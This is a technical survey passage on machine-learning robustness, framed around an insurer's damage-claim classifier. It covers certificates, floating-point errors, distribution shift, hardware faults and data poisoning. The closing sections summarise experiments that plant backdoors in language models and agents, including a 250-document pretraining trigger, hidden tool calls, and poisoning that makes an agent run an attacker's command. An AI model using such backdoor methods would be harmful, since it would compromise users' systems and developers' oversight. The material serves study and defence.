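The results below are for ℓ2 radii. The smoothing figures come from Lin and colleagues, who used σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples. The networks and training data differ between methods, so the table is not a controlled comparison.

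| Method | Images | Accuracy at radius 0 | Radius | Certified accuracy | Cost per photo | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% | One run of the network | Deterministic |
| Smoothing, trained with noise | CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 0.5 | 41.4% | 9.8 seconds | Probabilistic |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 0.5 | 81.1% | 0.7 seconds | Rests on an approximation |
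| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% | One run of the network | Deterministic |
| Smoothing, trained with noise | ImageNet | 56.5% | 1.0 | 34.6% | 123.5 seconds | Probabilistic |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | ImageNet | 67.0% | 1.0 | 46.5% | 10.8 seconds | Rests on an approximation |

On ImageNet, standard smoothing certifies 12 percentage points more photos than LipNeXt at the same radius, but takes about two minutes per photo. One such processor would need 34 hours to certify 1,000 photos from a hailstorm. Smoothing's guarantee can also fail through bad luck in the sampling. With a 0.1% risk per photo, up to about ten of every 10,000 certificates could be wrong. Hu and colleagues consider even this too much for security-critical uses. For an insurer that caps automatic payments at 500 euros, the risk is minor compared with ordinary classification errors.

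Laplace-bridged smoothing is much faster because it runs the network once on the photo instead of running it on noisy copies. It assumes that the network is roughly linear near the photo and calculates how noise would affect the output. It then draws its 100,000 samples from a simple distribution that approximates the resulting probabilities. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, the time to compute one certificate for a small network fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

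Lin and colleagues' own results suggest that their method breaks the formal guarantee, although they describe it as intact. They applied the method to a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise and reported a certified accuracy of 75.2% at a radius of 1.0. When they used real noisy copies on a network trained in the same way, the vote was right on only 8.4% of images at radius 0, and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 0.0%. A valid bound on the real vote could not certify nine times as many correct answers as the vote produces. The 75.2% figure is no more plausible as a guarantee for the original network without voting, since ordinary networks on RobustBench have a robust accuracy of 0% at a radius of 0.5.

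The likely cause is the straight-line assumption, which holds for small noise. Here the noise is large, since σ = 0.5 is half the difference between black and white. The statistical bound covers only errors in sampling from the simple distribution. A theorem in the paper limits another part of the approximation error, but it requires a small spread in the scores and does not cover the straight-line error. The insurer could use the method as a quick estimate of which photos deserve closer checking, but not as proof.

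Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compared Lipschitz bounds and sampled smoothing more closely in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*. Their networks label every pixel of a street scene, for instance as road or pedestrian. For an ℓ2 radius of 0.17, the Lipschitz network certified 77.3% of pixels as correct in about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing certified 84.8% but took 63 seconds per image, so the researchers tested it on only 100 images. Smoothing is hardly an option for driving, where an answer must arrive immediately, but it could suit an insurer who can wait a minute for an answer on a disputed claim.

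### Whether certificates are worth having

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates by arguing that they end the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it. This is a real advantage, because no attack within the same budget can lower a correct certified accuracy. The paper also argues that resistance to small $\ell_p$ changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. This argument is weaker, because meeting the requirement currently reduces accuracy and attackers may make other kinds of changes.

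A fraudster who wants money for a car can change pixels in a photo by more than half a brightness step. A sticker that covers 1% of a 224-by-224 photo and changes the pixel values there by half their range produces an ℓ2 distance of about 19, thirty times the certified radius of 0.64. Cropping the photo or submitting a picture of another car changes the input even more, and a certificate covers neither. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users may expect more security from "guaranteed" robustness than the proofs provide, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing a certification method.

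Certificates are more useful when the input is short and its numbers have a plain meaning. If an insurer scored claims from 25 numbers, such as the amount and the age of the car, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.64 would cover a change of about 0.13 in all of them at once, which is enough to include many plausible exaggerations. The same methods can also certify other things, such as predictions under limited poisoning of the training data, or robust conformal sets, which are sets of possible answers.

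### When the computer rounds

Most certificates assume that a network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In a common 64-bit format with rounding downwards, a computer gets 0 if it adds the 1 before subtracting, but 1 if it adds it afterwards. A proof about the network's formula may therefore not apply to the program that runs on the insurer's machines.

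In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much this matters for three image classifiers. He looked for pairs of inputs in which one had a certificate and the other, within the certified distance, or radius, got a different answer. He found such pairs for all three networks in the usual 32-bit format, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit numbers, which save memory and time, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii researchers normally use for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, he found no false certificate for any test image in the 32-bit format.

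The result changed when an attacker could choose the network's parameters. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a network for handwritten digits and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps practically cancel. But 32-bit numbers near a million are spaced 1/16 apart, so a computer that adds a million to 0.03 and then subtracts a million gets 0. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. On similarly altered networks for clothing and CIFAR-10 images, he refuted 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) of the certificates. His search may have missed others. This is a serious risk for an insurer that downloads a network from a stranger, because the insurer can't detect the manipulation from the network's accuracy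 or its certificates.

Murray's remedy calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the radius and requires a correspondingly larger margin. The check still takes milliseconds per input and rejects all the false certificates he had found. It rejected few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements before deployment recovered most of those lost.

Mistakes in the certifying program can do more damage than rounding errors. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found exploitable errors in earlier programs and wrote a replacement whose code they proved correct. Brau and colleagues report that in one of Tobler, Syeda and Murray's demonstrations, an earlier program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images as robust within a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share of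 the images had adversarial examples within that distance.

A common source of such errors is power iteration, which approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. If the true constant is 1 and the program stops at 0.8, every radius is 25% too large. Other procedures approach the constant from above, so stopping early makes the radius too small, which is safe. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. Testers should therefore attack certified photos as well. A single adversarial example within a deterministic certificate's radius proves that the certifier, or the arithmetic it assumes, is wrong.

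## Handling noise, changed conditions and hardware faults

Disturbances such as a dirty lens, a misspelt word or a flipped memory bit happen by accident, so testers can sample them at random and estimate how often they cause errors. The estimate applies only to the conditions they sampled. To test against an attacker, who chooses disturbances for the harm they do, testers have to search for the worst case.

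### Kinds of distribution shift

Let X stand for a photo and Y for its correct label. P(X) describes how often each kind of photo arrives, and P(Y | X) how likely each label is for a given photo. One can also start from the labels, with P(Y) for their mix and P(X | Y) for what the photos with a given label look like. Both routes lead to the same joint distribution:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

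A distribution shift is a change in this joint distribution between training and use. Its name depends on which factor changes.

| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | Case in the claims system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | New phone cameras brighten shadows, but a given dent is as severe as before |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | A hailstorm brings a flood of minor claims, so the share of severe ones falls |
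| Concept drift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Often $P(X)$ | A new repair rule requires workshops to replace any cracked bumper with a sensor behind it, so some "minor" photos now show severe damage |

Label shift can make a classifier's flags less reliable even when it recognises each kind of damage as well as before. Suppose it catches 90% of severe cases and wrongly flags 10% of minor ones. If 300 of 1,000 claims are severe, it flags 270 severe and 70 minor cases, so 79% of its flags are right. If only 50 are severe, it flags 45 severe and 95 minor cases, so 32% of its flags are right and reviewers spend most of their time on minor damage.

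An insurer that knows the new mix can correct the scores without retraining. It converts each score to odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the new population odds of severe damage to the old, here (0.05/0.95) / (0.30/0.70), or about 0.12. For example, a score of 0.6 is odds of 1.5. The correction reduces these to 0.18, which is a score of about 0.16. This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities and minor damage looks as it did in training. Hail leaves round dents that the classifier has rarely seen, so a real storm also brings covariate shift, and the correction is only partly right.

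Under concept drift, the photos can look the same as before, so the insurer can't detect the change by monitoring only the photos. It needs labels made under the new rule, both to detect the change and to retrain the model.

### How a corruption test works

A corruption test applies ordinary damage such as blur, noise or heavy compression to images with known labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photos at five severities each. They compared a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

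$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

E is the error rate for corruption type c at severity s, and mCE is the mean corruption error. If a network's error rates under fog are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% and AlexNet's are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%, the corruption error for fog is 200/400, or 50%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

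ImageNet-C was meant to test how networks trained on clean photos handle unfamiliar ones. Today's large models learn from billions of web images, many of them already blurred or compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as photos rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures or cut into bent vertical lines. It applies each at five intensities to 4,368 photos in 16 categories. Accuracy fell much more steeply than on ImageNet-C and varied more among the 58 models tested. The best models still roughly matched the best of 19 human participants on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three.

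How severe an image corruption looks to people is a poor guide to how much it reduces a model's accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 combinations of corruption and severity. On one set of multiple-choice questions, strong darkening lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur, which looks far less drastic, lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging or warping the image caused the largest losses.

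Averages can hide such losses. For one of the models, Molmo2-8B, 38 of the 42 mild corruptions lowered accuracy by at most one point, but the worst of all 133 settings lowered it by 33.9 points. Molmo2-8B answered 88.4% of the questions correctly with the image and about 40% without it, so that one corruption removed about 70% of the benefit of seeing the image. An insurer should therefore report the loss from the worst corruption as well as the mean loss, and its tests should include any resizing that its upload page performs.

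Everyday edits also affect models that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six such models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of edit, including compression and changes in brightness. They found that the models were generally not robust, though further training helped.

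### Typing errors and rewording

Claim letters contain typing errors, which usually have a modest effect on average accuracy. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on two altered versions of each of 4,200 French questions. Neighbouring-key typos in about 10% of the words lowered accuracy by between 0.89 and 4.02 percentage points, depending on the model. Missing accents and apostrophes lowered it less.

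In most cases where an answer changed from right to wrong, the model had given its top two choices similar probabilities. Confidence could also overstate accuracy on altered text. When one model was about 46% confident, it was right 51% of the time on the original questions but only 34% of the time on the heavily altered ones. An automatic spelling checker recovered part of the lost accuracy. Across all three kinds of alteration, accuracy for the smallest Qwen model fell from 73.96% to 72.17%, then rose to 73.10% after correction. However, Yu and colleagues left all numbers intact, so their results do not cover the typing error that matters most in a claim letter, an extra zero in the amount.

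Noise that lowers accuracy only slightly can still make confidence thresholds unreliable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set thresholds so that the answers above them would be 95% accurate. The thresholds met that target on clean text for every system tested but missed it on noisy text, even though typing errors and similar noise lowered one system's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average.

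The effect of typing errors also depends on the task and the model. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that they reduced performance more in mathematical reasoning than in simple classification. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared 41 models at recognising what a user wants. The most accurate model on clean text was not the one whose accuracy fell least with typing errors.

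Rewording a problem can cause more model errors than misspelling words in it. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase benchmark problems about 20 times each and a second model discard versions that changed the answer. On grade-school mathematics, the model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the problems as originally worded. It solved only 38.2% of them in every wording, and 99.2% in at least one.

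A model that solved each wording with an independent probability of 95% would solve all 21 versions of a problem only 34% of the time, so the 38.2% does not mean that rewording lowers Phi-4's score by 55 points. Thakur and colleagues also did not compare the second model's checks with human judgment, so some rewordings may have changed the problem. The result still suggests that one test of one wording is weak evidence of how a model will handle a particular claim letter. Published scores are more useful for choosing between models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions of six benchmarks and found that the scores of 34 models fell but their ranking stayed fairly stable.

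### Missing and mislabelled data

If a claim form lacks a repair estimate and the database stores 0 euros, the claim looks like a very cheap repair. *DAAF* (2026) measured the effect of this mistake on a program that detects failures of AI agents from several signals. The program's score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, where guessing gives 50%. On one dataset, it scored 73.9% when the researchers marked absent signals as missing or filled in the average, but 48.0% when they filled in zeros. The first two methods gave identical results, so the experiment supports avoiding zeros but does not show which alternative is better.

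A language model can make up a plausible answer when it lacks information. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models reference material that often covered only some parts of a three-part question. The models made unsupported claims about 71% and 90% of the parts the material did not cover. One extra sentence, telling them to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The reduced rates were 2% and 9% when a stricter model judged the answers.

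With that instruction, the remaining errors were mostly overstatements, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a fixed requirement of 6.5. An insurer's agent could make the same mistake with a clause that "usually" covers parked cars. The test had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the instruction takes almost no effort to add.

Larger models also answer too confidently at times. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 responded as if nothing were missing in 8% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%, with GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 in between, according to judge models from other companies. These rates may be too low, because the stricter of two independent clinicians objected to more answers than any of the judge models did. They may also be too high,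 because 14 of the 33 shortened prompts that Afrasyab examined were still answerable.

Random errors in training labels do less harm than consistent ones because they tend to cancel out. If someone replaces half of the labels in a balanced two-category data set with coin flips, half of the replacements are right, so 75% of all labels are still correct. In an experiment of this kind on six data sets, *TabICLv2* (2026) found that two newer models for tabular data tended to lose less accuracy than older methods based on decision trees. If one careless assessor instead labels every hail dent "severe", the errors are consistent and the classifier learns them.

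### Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. For a photo classifier, developers choose a set of random changes T, such as darkening, blurring and compressing, and minimise the average loss over them:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(\phi,\, t(x),\, y)\big]$$

Adversarial training replaces the inner average in this formula with a maximum. Augmentation doesn't have to search for the worst change, so it adds little computation to a training step. But the label must still be correct after each change. If a crop removes the dent or a blur hides a hairline crack, the copy trains the classifier to label an undamaged-looking door as severely damaged.

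Augmentation works best for the changes that developers anticipated. Li, Klein and colleagues further trained one network on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions they used in their test. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on photos overlaid with stickers, and from 51.2% to 93.6% on photos cut into vertical lines. Accuracy on undistorted photos fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. They trained the network this way to show that the distorted photos still contain enough information to classify them, and they advise against using this training to make models robust in general. They also cite earlier evidence that some augmentation methods did well on ImageNet-C only because their changes resembled the test's corruptions.

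An insurer that knows which cameras its customers use can accept that limitation and imitate those cameras in training. Augmentation cannot help with the new repair rule, because every altered copy keeps the old label.

### Training for the worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation changes what training minimises. Instead of the average loss on the training distribution P, it minimises the loss on the worst distribution Q in a chosen neighbourhood U(P):

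$$\min_{\phi}\; \max_{Q \in U(P)}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[L(\phi,\, x,\, y)\big]$$

In a common version, developers divide the data into groups and let Q be any mixture of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training minimises that group's loss. Suppose 90% of the insurer's photos show cars in daylight and 10% at night, and the insurer has to choose between two classifiers.

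| Classifier | Loss in daylight | Loss at night | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training selects A, while worst-group training selects B. B also has the lower average loss once night photos make up more than a sixth of the total, as they might in winter. Below that share, using B gives most customers a slightly worse classifier so that a minority gets a much better one.

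The choice depends on the neighbourhood. If the insurer allows only mixtures with up to 15% night photos, the worst-case losses are 0.205 for A and 0.215 for B, so the method picks A, as ordinary training does. If it allows up to 30%, the losses are 0.31 and 0.23, and the method picks B. If the insurer instead groups photos by phone brand, and 10% of each brand's photos are night photos, A has a loss of 0.17 in every group and again looks better, so its weakness at night goes unnoticed.

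If the photos aren't divided into groups, the neighbourhood can contain every moderate reweighting of individual photos. The worst case then puts extra weight on the photos with the highest losses, many of which may have the wrong label. Adversarial training uses the same formula with a neighbourhood in which every photo can move by up to ε, and it gives no special protection against a change in the share of night photos. A wider neighbourhood covers more possible future conditions, but training must then account for many that will never occur.

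To train for the worst group, the computer can keep a weight for each group and raise it after each step by an amount that depends on that group's loss. With equal starting weights and A's losses, multiplying each weight by e to the power of the loss and rescaling gives 0.33 for daylight and 0.67 for night, so the next step puts more emphasis on night photos. But a very large network may fit every training photo perfectly, which leaves both losses near zero, and the weights then make little difference. Developers have to stop training early or restrict the network in some other way, and check the worst group's results on photos the network has not seen.

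### What a flipped bit does

The usual 32-bit format stores a number as one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary values, it represents

$$(-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 1.\text{fraction} \times 2^{\,\text{exponent} - 127}$$

In 32-bit floating point, 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, the stored exponent becomes 254 and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping any one of the other 31 bits leaves the number between −0.5 and 1, and flipping the last fraction bit changes it by only about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

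If the top exponent bit flips in one of the −0.01 weights of the linear classifier from the earlier sections, the weight becomes about −3.4 × 10³⁶. Every photo in which the pixel it multiplies is not completely black then gets a huge negative raw score, so the classifier rates nearly every wreck as minor damage, without crashing or giving an error message.

A fault can be transient, as when cosmic radiation flips a bit once, or permanent, as when a circuit breaks. Intermittent faults come and go, for instance with temperature. Faults also occur outside memory. A processor can read the right numbers but calculate a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

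### How often hardware errs

Uncorrected memory errors are rare on a single machine but common in a large data centre. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports that during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 graphics processors (GPUs), Meta recorded 72 interruptions from memory errors that the hardware detected but could not correct. That is one every 18 hours for the whole cluster, or about one every 34 years per GPU. At the same rate, an insurer with eight GPUs would see one roughly every four years.

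Silent corruption is harder to count because it produces no error message. Meta (2025) estimates about one fault per thousand devices, up from one per million for the bit flips that engineers used to worry about, and links the increase to denser chips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

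Ma and colleagues also studied real faulty machines, whereas most researchers inject artificial errors. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same language model on each one and on a healthy machine. They fixed the order of all operations, so any difference between the results had to come from a fault.

Error rates varied widely between machines. On the worst one, about 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while three showed no errors in that experiment. The errors changed the training gradient by at most 5.1% of its size in any step. Training loss usually stayed close to normal even as the parameters drifted away from those of the healthy machine, so a normal loss curve is weak evidence that the hardware worked correctly. During further training of existing models, the loss jumped on some machines, and in some cases the fault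 ruined the parameters completely.

### Correcting, checking and repeating

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. In a small example, four data bits and three check bits occupy positions 1 to 7. The first check requires an even number of ones in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second in 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third in 4, 5, 6 and 7. If bit 6 flips, the second and third checks fail and the first passes. Only position 6 is covered by the second and third checks but not the first, so the memory flips that bit back. If two bits flip, this small code wrongly flips a third bit that was correct. Codes used in practice typically add eight check bits to 64 data bits, which lets them correct one flipped bit and detect two.

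Faults in the stacked memory of modern GPUs can corrupt many neighbouring bits at once, which is more than such codes can handle. GPUs can also replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, but this sometimes fails. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports five such failures and ten double-bit errors in the early operation of one system with H100s.

Stronger error-correcting codes are possible, but they can slow the system. *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues, 2025) proposed using cheaper memory chips without built-in correction and having the memory controller do all the correction, with more protection for more important data. In tests with up to one bit in a thousand wrong, a language model kept 78% of its normal speed and at least 94% of its normal accuracy on two benchmarks.

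A range check can catch the most harmful bit flips because they produce values far outside the normal range. If all weights of the linear classifier lie between −0.05 and 0.05, a program can replace anything outside that range with zero. For the weight that became −3.4 × 10³⁶, this leaves an error of at most 0.01 in the raw score. The check would miss a flipped sign in that weight, but this would change the score by at most 0.02. Range checks protect deep networks less well, because an error within the normal range can grow from layer to layer. An attacker can also deliberately flip several bits that pass the check.

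Error-correcting memory and range checks on stored weights don't catch miscalculations. To detect these, the system can repeat the work on another device and compare the results, or run it on three and take the majority result. Checksums require less computation for the multiplications that take up most of a network's time. Suppose a layer has the weight rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and receives the input (5, 6). Its outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the rows first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the input also gives 56. If a faulty chip returns 47 instead of 39, the outputs add up to 64 and the check fails. A layer with thousands of rows needs only one extra row for this check, though the check must tolerate small rounding differences.

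Developers can also undo damage during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) tested a method that repeats the latest training step when it detects a suspicious parameter update. This limited the harm in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Such a detector can miss slow damage, since some large errors fade while others bias all later updates, as *TrainSDC* (2026) points out.

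The textbook chapter *Robust AI* estimates that error correction uses 12 to 25% more memory bandwidth, redundant processing uses two to three times the energy, and continuous monitoring uses 5 to 15% more computation. For claims of up to 500 euros, an insurer is unlikely to run every photo through three machines. It can instead score a fixed set of photos every night and compare the results with stored ones. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study tests its machines in a similar way, with a small training run whose correct results it already knows. Such a test may miss a fault that appears only under heavy load.

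## Protecting the data a model learns from

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. Error-correcting memory and checksums protect numbers that a machine has already stored, but they cannot show whether a training example was genuine when it arrived. The insurer's classifier is exposed to poisoning because claimants' photos can end up in its next training set. Its language model is exposed because another company trained it, largely on web pages that strangers can edit.

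### What poisoning can achieve

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poisoning attacks by their goal. Untargeted poisoning makes a model perform worse overall, for instance by adding thousands of photos with random labels to its training data. Targeted poisoning makes it fail on particular inputs, such as photos of one fraudster's car. A backdoor makes it misbehave on any input that contains a trigger, such as the bumper sticker in the first section. Testing a model's accuracy on clean data can reveal untargeted poisoning but often misses the other two.

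For language models, researchers often measure general damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among at each step. If poisoning raises perplexity on clean text from 10 to 11, the damage is 10%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates this damage to the poisoned share of the training data, and finds that the relationship changes with the model and the length of training.

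Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tried a targeted attack that resembles the insurer's problem. They trained two small language models to sort security alerts into malicious and benign, using 1,000 correctly labelled alerts and 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice that were all labelled benign. In the test, both models labelled every malicious alert from Alice as benign, while scoring 82.7% on ordinary alerts.

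A simpler possible explanation for these figures is that a model called every alert malicious before training and every alert benign afterwards. The two scores of such a model would add up to 100%, as 17.3% and 82.7% do. One of the models did score 17.3% before training, when it never called an alert from Alice benign. Results for malicious alerts from other users would settle the question, but Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how the poisoned models treated them.

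### How a few examples move a decision boundary

Suppose a simple classifier measures the depth of a dent and places its boundary halfway between the average minor dent and the average severe one. Ten minor dents average 2 cm and ten severe ones average 8 cm, so the boundary is at 5 cm. An attacker adds two photos of 14 cm dents labeled "minor". The average for minor dents rises to (10 × 2 + 2 × 14) / 12 = 4 cm and the boundary moves to 6 cm, so the classifier now labels severe dents between 5 and 6 cm as minor. With 1,000 more correctly labeled photos of each kind, the same attack would move the boundary by only about 0.01 cm.

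Clean data gives less protection against poisoning when the model is flexible, because a neural network can change its decision boundary in one region without changing it elsewhere. If the training set contains half a million petrol cars but only three electric vans, adding five mislabelled electric vans may determine how the network scores such vans. A backdoor is the extreme case because no clean photo shows the attacker's sticker, so even a very large number of clean photos gives the network no evidence about how to treat it.

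*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network on correctly labeled images of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, and on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The network classified 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labeled images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

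They explain this with a regression that has one weight, *a*, for the task and another, *b*, for the trigger. Suppose every poisoned example has a task feature of 2 and a trigger feature of 1, and producing the planted behaviour requires 2*a* + *b* = 1. Training usually favours small weights, and the smallest solution is *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2, so the trigger accounts for only a fifth of the behaviour. Clean examples contain the same task without the trigger or the behaviour, which requires 2*a* = 0. That leaves *b* = 1, so the trigger now produces the behaviour by itself.

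### The 250-document experiment

Pretraining, a language model's first and longest training stage, uses huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. Earlier work on poisoning this stage assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that would be 260 million tokens, which few attackers could plant.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents could compromise models of different sizes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, making eight combinations of size and data. They trained each combination separately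 with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers counted an attack as a success if the perplexity of the model's output was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it.

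With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The backdoor also took hold at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

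In further experiments, Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered most, although the model needed more of them when many appeared in the same training step. Training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

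The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German in more than 80% of attempts after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. However, the number needed also depended on the learning rate, and with 1,000 examples in total it fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised that rate sixteenfold.

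The experiment planted a simple behaviour, gibberish, and a more complicated one may need more examples. The poisoned documents went straight into the training data, whereas a developer would normally filter web text first. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic safety training. In a small test on the language switch, 100 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot write them.

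### What the 2026 experiments add

In later experiments, *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in an agent during fine-tuning, and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as a backdoor trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned pretraining data so that an agent would later run an attacker's command on its user's computer.

| Experiment | Training stage | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
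|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Succeeded at every model size |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switch to German | 50 to 90 | Over 80% success |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Further training | Attacker's answer at a chosen input length | 90 | 91% success on average |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | About 1,000 | Often succeeded, but never below 750 |
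| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Attacker's command, after clean later training | 2,500 | Worked on 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | The same | About 500,000 | Worked on 20.0% of prompts |

In 161 runs, *SilentCall* confirmed that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data. The minimum was 750 examples, even where they made up almost half of the data. But the table shows that 250 is not a universal threshold. The methods and measures of success differ too much to attribute the gaps to the complexity of the behaviour alone.

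Hu and colleagues come closest to a realistic attack. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to train each model as an agent. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the attack worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general tests. The rows in the table use a rarer trigger that an attacker has to plant in the agent's input, and each comes from a single run of the largest model.

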